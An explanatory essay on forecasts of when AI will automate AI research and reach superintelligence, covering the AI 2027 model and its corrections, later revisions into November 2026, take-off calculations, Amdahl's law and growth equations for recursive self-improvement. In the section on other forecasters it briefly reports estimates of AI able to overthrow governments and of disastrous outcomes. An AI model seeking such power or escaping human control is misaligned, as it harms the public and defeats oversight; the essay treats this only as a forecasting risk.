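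In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the past data and that their case for the superexponential one had been underdeveloped. But they now had two arguments for that curve, and concluded that they should have given it more weight than the original 45%.

The stronger argument starts from the definition of a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If some finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the horizon must become infinite at that amount, but an exponential curve would still be finite there. The forecasters thought critics who found this strange were treating the horizon as a measure of how hard a task is in itself. An infinite horizon in METR's sense only requires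 an AI to do everything people can do, even though some tasks will always be too hard for any AI.

This establishes that the curve must bend upwards at some point if AI is to surpass people at every length of task, but not when the bend begins or that it takes the form of a constant 10% reduction. A horizon that grew exponentially until it reached several years and then rose abruptly would also be consistent with the argument, and would give a much later date.

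The other argument is that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes general skill at pursuing long projects, so an AI that acquires this skill should improve at tasks of many lengths at once. This is plausible, but it conflicts with titotal's point about the scarcity of examples, and neither side had data to show which effect is larger.

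### What the errors were worth

titotal also found places where the write-up misdescribed the code. One error in the code turned out to matter a good deal. In step 4, the program has to estimate how much AI speeds up research at each point between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder, and a bug gave the wrong values in between. When titotal ran the model backwards to see what it implied about earlier years, the result fitted neither plausible past speed-ups nor METR's data.

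The forecasters blamed the bug for most of this. After they fixed it, the past speed-ups looked much better and the superexponential curve fitted METR's data much better, but the exponential curve fitted worse. They admitted that the better fit was luck, since they hadn't run this check before publishing.

Fixing the bug made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. The group had promised to pay people who found mistakes, and gave titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After the forecasters addressed all the points the two had raised and a few of their own, the median from the time-horizon method with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

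The forecasters called this sort of correction normal for a young field, and noted that a story set in 2027 still had a substantial chance of coming true. But the corrections moved the date from August 2027 to November 2029 without any new evidence about AI. That nearly doubled the wait, counted from the forecast's publication, from 28 months to 55.

### Whether to publish such a model

titotal thought that people shouldn't make life decisions on the strength of a model that lacks both a strong theoretical justification and a good fit to existing data. Asked for an alternative, titotal declined to offer one, on the grounds that any such model would be shaky and would encourage overconfidence. The better course was to find plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

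The forecasters replied that people can't avoid relying on some view of the date. Law school is expensive up front and its benefits are spread over a career, so the decision to go depends partly on how soon AI might do the work. Ignoring the question means assuming that AGI is far off. They thought "vibes" combined with a model were better than vibes alone, and compared their work to war games about Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though nobody expects a real war to unfold as the game did.

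They also questioned what it means to plan for extreme uncertainty. It could mean spreading the probability of AGI evenly over the next thousand years, or giving at least a little weight to company executives who expect it soon, and the two readings lead to very different plans.

Publishing the model also helped to correct it, since outsiders found the bug only because they could read the code. And if a model makes predictions about the next year or two, people can check them before AGI arrives. These are good reasons to publish a flawed model, but they don't fully answer titotal's worry about the audience. Almost a million people visited the project's website in the first few weeks, and most of them were never likely to see a correction to one method in a supplement.

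### December 2025: three to five years later

The AI Futures Model replaced the old forecast in December 2025. It used time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. It then projected when a company would reach that amount, given its computing power, its staff and the help it gets from AI.

The dates that the group published between April 2025 and November 2026 are hard to compare, because the milestone, the method and the person responsible all vary:

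| Published | Milestone | Median or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 (time-horizon method, Lifland's inputs) |
| 2025, after corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 (same method and inputs) |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2031 (new model, Lifland's central inputs) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), mid-2032 (Lifland) |
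| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), earlier by a similar amount (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 (all the forecasters) |

To explain the December change, the AI Futures Project compared single runs of the old and new models with every input at its central value. The old one gave January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential curve. The new one gave December 2031, so the shift is between three and five years. The group broke down the larger figure:

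| Change | Delay | New data or new assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Revised inputs, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year | 0.6 years from slower measured growth in 80% horizons, the rest from judgement |
| A smaller speed-up from AI before it automates coding | 2 years | Assumption, including the bug |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | Revised projection |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year | Assumption |

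Little more than a tenth of the five years came from measurements of AI progress. The largest part came from a change in how the forecasters modelled AI's help with research. In the old model they had assumed, without realising it, that if AI made research permanently twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast forever. But discoveries get harder to find, so the same effort yields less over time.

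They also lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding. In the old write-up, each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplied the speed-up by the same factor. If a superhuman coder would make research four times as fast, an AI halfway there, counted in tenfold increases, would already make it twice as fast. The new model gave much smaller speed-ups at intermediate stages. Half of this difference came from the bug and half from a change of view.

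The forecast date was still very sensitive to the shape of the curve. If Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential curve with an exponential one and kept his other inputs, the date for an automated coder moved back five years, to 2034. If he also used the faster recent doubling time for horizons, about four months, the date was 2030.

The forecasters then adjusted the results using their own judgment. Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes, and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. In April he had also chosen a later date than the model's, 2030 instead of December 2028, and he was glad he had. His final forecast gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. Kokotajlo thought the benchmark trends would more likely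 than not slow within a year or two.

### April and August 2026: earlier again

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantities they had predicted was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, newer data suggested about 75%. In AI 2027, the take-off from automated coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, if nothing else changed.

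A writer for the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. The measure closest to the mechanism was how much AI speeds up coding, and by the group's own estimate that was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the forecasters replied that the revenue of AI companies had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it is weak evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research.

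In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028. He did so partly because of new measurements from Time Horizon 1.1, METR's revised test, which the project had started using. The forecasting model's structure had been in place for only three months.

By this time there was more reason to doubt forecasts that relied so much on time horizons, because an AI's horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. The writer had expected a factor of only four. For tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than on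 METR's suite.

A factor of 20 is a little over four doublings. If horizons grow exponentially, doubling every four months, choosing easily checked tasks instead of METR's would bring the date forward by about 17 months. A forecaster could correct for this by requiring a longer horizon on the easily checked tasks, but would still have to decide what horizon an automated coder would need.

In August, Lifland and colleagues looked for a measure without this problem and added two, company revenue and coding uplift. They preferred uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they tracked the amount above 1 and estimated how quickly it doubles. If uplift is now 1.5, successive doublings of that amount take uplift to 2, 3, 5 and 9. The forecast date is when uplift reaches the level of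 an automated coder.

This is closer to the definition of an automated coder, but good data on uplift are scarce. Kokotajlo had said in December that he would prefer to extrapolate from high-quality studies done every six months for several years, but no such series existed. The August dates moved only slightly earlier, and the forecasters were somewhat more confident in them because the methods and evidence had improved.

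### November 2026: a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, putting the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

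This was the main reason they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on one arriving before 2029. The new post gives dates for this later milestone instead of the automated coder. But an AI that can take over AI research can also take over the coding involved, so coding should be automated by the same date or earlier.

The group used several methods, and most of them gave dates in 2027:

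| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help with research per point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
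| Keeping only the runs of the August model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November | February 2027 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it may look, because much of the evidence, including METR's estimate and the figures on automation, came from a single company. Several methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates might be too late. Staff might also overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the date too early.

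The August model gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a very low probability, so the few runs the last method selected were extreme in other respects too. They typically had AI with the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which is one reason the date is so early. If the model's structure was wrong, and not just its inputs, selecting these runs would not correct the mistake. When the forecasters also required AI to have been speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later.

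The revision clearly came from new data, unlike the one in December 2025. But the same data undermined the December revision, which had pushed the date back by two years largely because the forecasters expected AI to give only modest help before it automated coding. METR's estimate suggested that the help had become large much sooner. The forecasters considered changes to their model's inputs and structure to explain why it had not predicted this, but could not reach a firm conclusion.

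The size of the revision also depends on accepting METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, progress was 1.3 times as fast overall and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, so AI alone made progress only about 1.24 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, this is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the 2025 post on time horizons, had expected for the year. The low end would therefore have required little change to forecasts like his, while the high end would have justified a larger change than Lifland and colleagues made.

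### Who else moved, and who did not

Paul Christiano, by then a member of OpenAI's board but speaking in a personal capacity, made the most alarming forecast that month. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano also thought that pressing ahead at full speed had a 50% chance of ending disastrously, and he called for a pause in work on better frontier algorithms.

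Christiano's one-in-three chance in a year is close to the low end of the 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues gave for an AI that dominates top human experts before 2028. But his milestone is more demanding, since an AI could match top experts without being able to defeat a state. His new date fits the gradual take-off he argued for in 2018 if its modest early acceleration has already begun.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and later joined METR, was similarly worried. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The reporter described the idea that AI could overthrow the government within six months as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover. Most of them thought such risks were more likely a few years away.

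Patel's own forecast was less extreme but a larger change of position. By his account, he had spent the previous year and a half arguing that AI models lack basic abilities to learn, which limits their productivity. In November he published an essay predicting that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*). But he hadn't abandoned his earlier view, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he still thought it totally wrong to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

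One reader objected that people who use AI at work every day see nothing like what Patel describes. This is evidence about how useful current models are in that reader's job, but it is weaker evidence about 2030, because Patel's forecast relies on AI first speeding up the research that produces better models.

Mowshowitz thought the forecasters were right to revise their forecasts but should have done so sooner. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold about six weeks before METR's report, and he asked whether people had really needed METR's report to believe what AI companies were already saying about their own progress. But companies have an interest in appearing to be ahead, so it was reasonable to give an outside estimate more weight. Mowshowitz also worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility.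 He would have been surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil still expected a much slower path. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference and that either figure justified serious preparation. But Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. The medians alone make their disagreement look much larger than it was, because a median doesn't show how much probability a forecaster gives to early dates.

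The recent record gives some support to the people who changed their forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd counted his own forecasts among those that were too slow. These forecasts covered near-term progress, though, and someone who underestimated it could still be right that full automation is far away.

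Naam objected to the measurements themselves, arguing that testers favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out the messiness of real work. He also found that, in OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, the 80% horizon had grown far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply.

Redwood Research had also found shorter horizons on companies' internal tasks than on METR's suite, but thought the gap was only two- or threefold and not growing rapidly. If horizons on real work are always three times shorter but double every four months like those on METR's suite, automation arrives only about six months later. If they are growing more slowly, as Naam found, the delay gets longer with every remaining doubling. His evidence covers four months at one company, which is too short to establish a growth rate.

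## From automated coding to superintelligence: the later steps of the models

Most of the forecasts so far stop when AI can take over AI research. Forecasters have the least data on the rest of the path to superintelligence, because none of the systems along it exists yet. They have had to guess how much research remains and how much faster AI would do it.

### The AI 2027 take-off forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, assumes that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the *AI 2027* story, and estimates how long superintelligence would then take. It divides the path into three steps. The first leads from the superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which in this version also has to work 30 times as fast as the best human researcher, with 30 copies for every researcher on the staff. The second leads to a superintelligent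 AI researcher, which is vastly better than any human at AI research. The gap between it and the superhuman AI researcher is twice the gap between the superhuman AI researcher and the company's median researcher. The third leads to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

They made two estimates for each step. Human-only time is how long the company's researchers would need without AI, extra staff or extra hardware. The research speed-up is how many times faster software improves with AI than without it. The speed-up grows during each step as the AI gets better.

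| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years | July 2027 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | April 2028 |

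The speed-ups compress 118 years of human research into about one year. The calendar times for the individual steps add up to only nine months, but each has a long tail of slow outcomes, which pushes the median for the whole path later. For the last step, the 80% range for human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the 80% range for the arrival of ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

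The story wasn't derived directly from this forecast. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the forecast helped place the milestones relative to one another, but was otherwise mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. Making the story's take-off twice as fast or slow would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little. In the story ASI arrives in December 2027, four months before the forecast's median.

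### One step in full

Take the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. It contains 19 years of human-only work. At the start AI makes research 25 times as fast, and at the end 250 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the speed-up grows exponentially in between, so halfway through the work it is about 79. If H is the human-only time and m₁ and m₂ are the speed-ups at the start and the end, then:

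calendar time = (H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

With the numbers for this step:

(19 / 25) × (1 − 25/250) / ln 10 = 0.76 × 0.9 / 2.303 ≈ 0.30 years

That is about three and a half months. The first half of the work takes 2.7 months and the second half less than one.

Now suppose that AI helps only a fifth as much, so that the speed-up grows from 5 to 50:

(19 / 5) × (1 − 5/50) / ln 10 = 3.8 × 0.9 / 2.303 ≈ 1.5 years

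This step and the other two each take exactly five times as long, so the whole path takes nearly four years instead of nine months. If the step still starts at a speed-up of 25 and only the final speed-up is five times too high, it takes six and a half months. The estimate at the start of a step matters more than the one at the end, because the slow early part takes up most of the time.

### Where the estimates come from

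Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher. If it wasn't, its developer might only need new training environments, which they thought would take people about two years to build. They guessed about five years if training the missing skills took much more computation or needed a scientific advance.

The 19 years for the next step are extrapolated from this guess, on the assumption that equal percentage increases in total research effort produce equal gains in ability. By a rough count, it takes 10 years' worth of research to automate the median researcher and 5 more to match the best, which raises the total by half. The gap from the best researcher to a superintelligent one is twice as large, so the total has to rise by half twice more, from 15 to about 34, which adds 19 years. If the 5 years should have been 10, the same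 calculation gives 60. A range of 1 to 25 years for the original guess gives roughly 2 to 400.

The estimates of the speed-ups come from small surveys and much guesswork. A superhuman coder would write code perhaps 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways in which abundant coding would help, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts. They guessed a speed-up factor for each, multiplied the factors to get 5.8, and settled on 5.

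When they did this for a superhuman AI researcher, they got 417, which seemed too high to them. They preferred two other methods:

- One begins with researchers who work 30 times as fast but have no more computing power, so each hour of their work comes with a thirtieth as much. From informal polls, the forecasters guessed that this would cut progress to 22% of what the extra speed alone would give, making research about 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies this by 3, and making them all as good as the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5. An allowance for the lack of diversity among copies brings the result down to 26.
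- The other uses a survey in which five current or former employees of AI companies imagined 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers for overall AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with an average of about 5. The forecasters doubled this, because they were counting only progress in software, and multiplied it by 2.5 to make all the copies as good as the best researcher. This gave 24.

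The forecasters were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely. But both use the same factor of 2.5, which the forecasters got by asking eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. The same eight people's answers about judgement alone produced the speed-up of 250, and the 2,000 is extrapolated from that. The employees' unadjusted answer was 5, a fifth of the 25 in the forecast. There are good reasons to adjust the answers, but a critic who rejected the adjustments would arrive at the slower calculation above.

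No experiment yet tests these numbers. A company would need a superhuman AI researcher to measure how much one speeds up research. To measure how long humans alone would take, it would have to keep its staff from using AI for years while its competitors went ahead. Studies of current models measure how much weaker systems help. METR's November estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, for example, is relevant to how soon the take-off might start, but provides little evidence about whether a 25-fold speed-up can grow to 250-fold.

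Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland also consulted, expected slower progress, with about half a year for the first step and a year for the second. That is still very fast, and the forecasters had no better data.

### Amdahl's law

The most common objection to such large speed-ups comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then:

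overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Suppose AI does 90% of research work 100 times as fast. The overall speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9. The tenth that AI doesn't do then takes up 92% of the time. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only 10 times as fast. To make research 250 times as fast, AI would have to do at least 99.6% of the work, and to make it 2,000 times as fast, at least 99.95%.

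A critic on the forum LessWrong raised this objection, arguing that making a better model involves much more than running experiments. People also collect data, write tests and build simulated environments for training, and a field such as health care may need its own experts to judge the results. The critic thought AI was unlikely to speed up all of this work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this objection. If implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to 2, provided the amount of work stays fixed. AI that chooses much better experiments would reduce that work, because the company would need fewer of them for the same progress. The reply is sound where running experiments is the slow work, but it may not help much with the other activities the critic raises.

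Ryan Greenblatt gave a more direct answer, quoted in the critic's follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He argued that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at every part of the job, including whichever part would otherwise hold it back, so it leaves no tasks for people to do slowly. The critic accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone.

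But the definition doesn't make such a system any easier to build. The critic now suspected that the milestones would take longer to reach, especially because AI companies have much better tests for tidy tasks than for messy ones. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at nearly everything, a company must get AI to that level without the help of such a researcher.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how much Amdahl's law could delay progress. In this model, AI never automates all of AI research, so the remaining work always limits progress. But as that work shrinks, people's effort goes further. With half of the tasks automated, people can cover the work twice as fast, and with 99% automated, 100 times as fast. The median date for 99% automation is 2032, and most runs reach 300 to 3,000 times the current research output by 2035.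 The inputs are educated guesses, and the model isn't meant to predict the take-off to ASI. But it suggests that a few tasks that are hard to automate would slow an acceleration without necessarily preventing it.

The limit set by computing power is harder to remove by definition, because even a brilliant researcher has to wait for experiments to finish. One person who replied to the critic thought that much better judgement and flawless implementation could make experiments more than 100 times as useful. Their evidence was that the median employee of an AI company is perhaps 10 times worse than the best at using computing power. Another commenter imagined an AI company with only 300 mediocre researchers who think and write code 100 times more slowly than normal. The commenter argued that this company would surely fall far behind OpenAI, even with the same computing power, and that much faster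 and better researchers should therefore pull far ahead.

This comparison isn't quite symmetrical. The slow company's computers would often sit idle, so faster staff would help it a great deal. A company with superhuman researchers would have more good ideas than its computers could test, so how far it pulled ahead would depend on how well it chose which ideas to test.

### Replacing the gaps with research taste

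The December 2025 AI Futures Model makes this choice the centre of the take-off. Instead of estimating a fixed number of human years for each gap, the AI Futures Project simulates research continuously. The amount of useful research is roughly:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Taste is skill at choosing experiments. Throughput is how many experiments the company can run, which depends on coding labour and the computing power set aside for experiments. More research effort produces better software, which leads to AI that has better taste and writes code faster, but new ideas also get harder to find.

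Automated coding raises throughput a lot at first, but extra coders help less and less because the computing power is already in use. To keep accelerating without more hardware, a company needs its AI's research taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. In this case, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the one before, even with coding and computing power held fixed.

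In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In the AI 2027 forecast, each took about 30% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year in both, six doublings, nearly enough to go from 25 to 2,000, take about ten years in the new model's median case and three in AI 2027. The new model also adds computing power over time, so its take-offs are faster than this comparison suggests. The doublings get shorter in 38% of its simulations, and 17% are at least as aggressive as AI 2027.

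As a result, the take-off times vary widely. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that ASI arrives within a year of an automated coder and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. In the fastest runs, going from a superhuman AI researcher to ASI takes only months. In others, the acceleration fades, and ASI is delayed until more computing power is available.

Lifland then raised the two figures to 30% and 60%. He made the second, large adjustment mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These effects might keep a slow take-off going. Kokotajlo also shifted some probability towards faster take-offs. He trusted the model less about take-off than about the date of automated coding, and wasn't sure it was right to link early dates with fast take-offs. If AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have built up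 more computing power by then, and the take-off could be very fast.

The forecasters attribute most of the change since AI 2027 to how quickly they expect taste to improve. They estimated this from how quickly AI had gone from ordinary to expert human performance on various other measures. This uses more data than the old forecast, but it assumes that taste will improve as those other skills did and will keep improving in the same way beyond the best humans.

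People have begun to measure research taste. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, mentions a measure on which 50% means that a human researcher's taste is no longer better than the AI's, and reports 60% for Anthropic's Mythos model. This is thin evidence, and the score doesn't measure how much faster research goes when AI makes the choices. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) thinks models may become creative enough to replace human researchers at proposing new research directions if scaling trends continue. He relies on the overall trend across many benchmarks and acknowledges that each one has flaws.

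Such models are also hard to check against the past. METR's researcher wanted to run the simpler model on data from before 2026, but thought this probably wouldn't work because AI had automated very little research before 2025. Kokotajlo didn't expect much evidence on take-off speeds during 2026 either. He thought that, for now, disputes about how to model a take-off mattered more than better estimates of the inputs.

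### Aschenbrenner's shortcut

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used much simpler arithmetic in 2024. In Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of a series of essays, he took the existing rate of algorithmic progress and multiplied it. Better algorithms were adding about half an order of magnitude to effective compute each year, which makes five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000, in a decade. If automated researchers worked through this progress 10 times as fast, it would take a year:

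0.5 orders of magnitude per year × 10 = 5 orders of magnitude in one year

He compared the result to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He thought another jump of that size, starting from AI that already matched expert researchers, would lead to superintelligence.

The tenfold speed-up is his main assumption. He calculated that by 2027 the available chips could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers, roughly a million times the research effort of a leading company. He didn't expect progress to be a million times as fast, because computing power for experiments would run short. But he found it hard to believe that so many researchers couldn't use that computing power at least 10 times as well. His colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments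 would save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects.

He also accepted a version of Amdahl's law, in which the last 10% of a researcher's job might be especially hard to automate, but he thought this would cause a delay of only a couple of years. He expected the tenfold speed-up by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

Aschenbrenner's speed-up is smaller than the factor of 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a superhuman AI researcher, yet he also arrived at about a year because he thought superintelligence was much closer. He needed ten years' worth of human progress, while they needed 118, which would take nearly 12 years at his speed. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because his assumes the historical pace, which companies kept up by hiring people and buying hardware, while theirs assumes fixed staff and hardware as ideas get harder to find. He also had no separate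 estimate of how much effective compute superintelligence requires, only the analogy with schoolchildren.

Aschenbrenner thought perhaps the most compelling counterargument came from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why, if more researchers would speed up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics in the field contribute so little to the leading companies' progress. An obvious explanation is that academics lack the companies' computing power, which suggests that computing power limits progress. Automated researchers would have to share the same supply.

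### From AI research to everything else

These forecasts mostly describe AI getting better at AI research, which is only one of the tasks ASI has to master. Aschenbrenner left robotics and laboratory biology out of the first stage because a company doesn't need either to automate AI research. He expected superintelligent AI to solve robotics and make dramatic progress in other sciences within years.

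Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that extending an AI's superiority from AI research to all other cognitive work takes about half as much improvement as going from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. Lifland later admitted that the forecast hadn't justified this step thoroughly, but gave two reasons for the guess. First, an AI that can carry out long research projects in many different situations should be able to use the same skills elsewhere. Second, if it learns from far less data than people need, it can quickly learn what it needs to know about a new field.

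Greenblatt went further and argued that a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match the best human experts at basically everything except vision, which would leave only a small gap between AI research and general ability. But this is the same broad definition he used to answer the objection from Amdahl's law, and it has the same drawback. The more abilities forecasters require of a superhuman AI researcher, the later they should expect one to arrive.

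Misjudging the size of the gap would change the forecast little, as long as the speed-ups apply to the research it involves. If the last step required 380 years of human research instead of 95, it would take about six months longer. But the speed-ups are for software research. If an AI has to wait for a five-year clinical trial, that trial alone would last about 30 times as long as the forecast's entire last step.

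Whether an AI would have to wait depends on what ASI means. ASI has to be much better than the best drug developers, but it doesn't have to know the result of the trial in advance, since they don't either. It could design better trials and draw better conclusions from old ones. *AI 2027* similarly separates ASI, which arrives at the end of 2027, from robots that build more robots, which come the year after.

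It is less clear what happens in fields where experts learn mainly by doing the work. An experienced salesperson or manager knows things that nobody has written down, and a simulation can't easily supply them because its designers don't know how real customers and employees would react. An AI might need much less experience than a person, and copies working in thousands of firms could pool what they learn. But firms would have to deploy them first, and the copies may still have to wait months to learn whether a customer will renew a contract.

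## How strong the self-improvement loop is

Economists have studied for decades how research continues as ideas get harder to find. This also determines the speed of a take-off in the AI Futures Model, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion use a version of the economists' equation. The outcome depends on the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Once research is fully automated, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Most published estimates of r are above 1, but their margins of error usually include values below 1 as well.

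### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the basic equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI. They conclude that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and they want governments to require companies to report how far the automation has gone. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the paper has more than 20 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity.

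Like Aschenbrenner, they estimate the size of an automated workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 5×10⁵ tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The group says its estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

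How much such a workforce would speed up progress depends on the equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research effort. λ describes the effect of adding researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and research effort stays constant, software improves by the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage gain shrinks.

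Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β and c is a constant

The percentage growth rate is therefore c × A^ε. It rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if r = λ/β is larger than 1.

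Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and ε is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, because software improvements have recently been doubling the efficiency of AI training about that often. As on the superexponential curve for time horizons, all the doublings together fit into a finite time:

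4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months

After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. Two months later, the equation gives infinite quality. Chan and colleagues don't expect that to happen, because hardware speed is limited and some problems have to be solved in sequence.

The dates are very sensitive to r. If β is 1 and the first doubling always takes 4.5 months, the results are:

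| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Progress is ten times as fast after | Quality is infinite after | Improvement in software by the time progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | Never | Never | – |
| 1 | The same | Never | Never | – |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 5 years | 5.6 years | 10 billion-fold |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.6 years | 2.9 years | 100,000-fold |
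| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 19 months | 370-fold |
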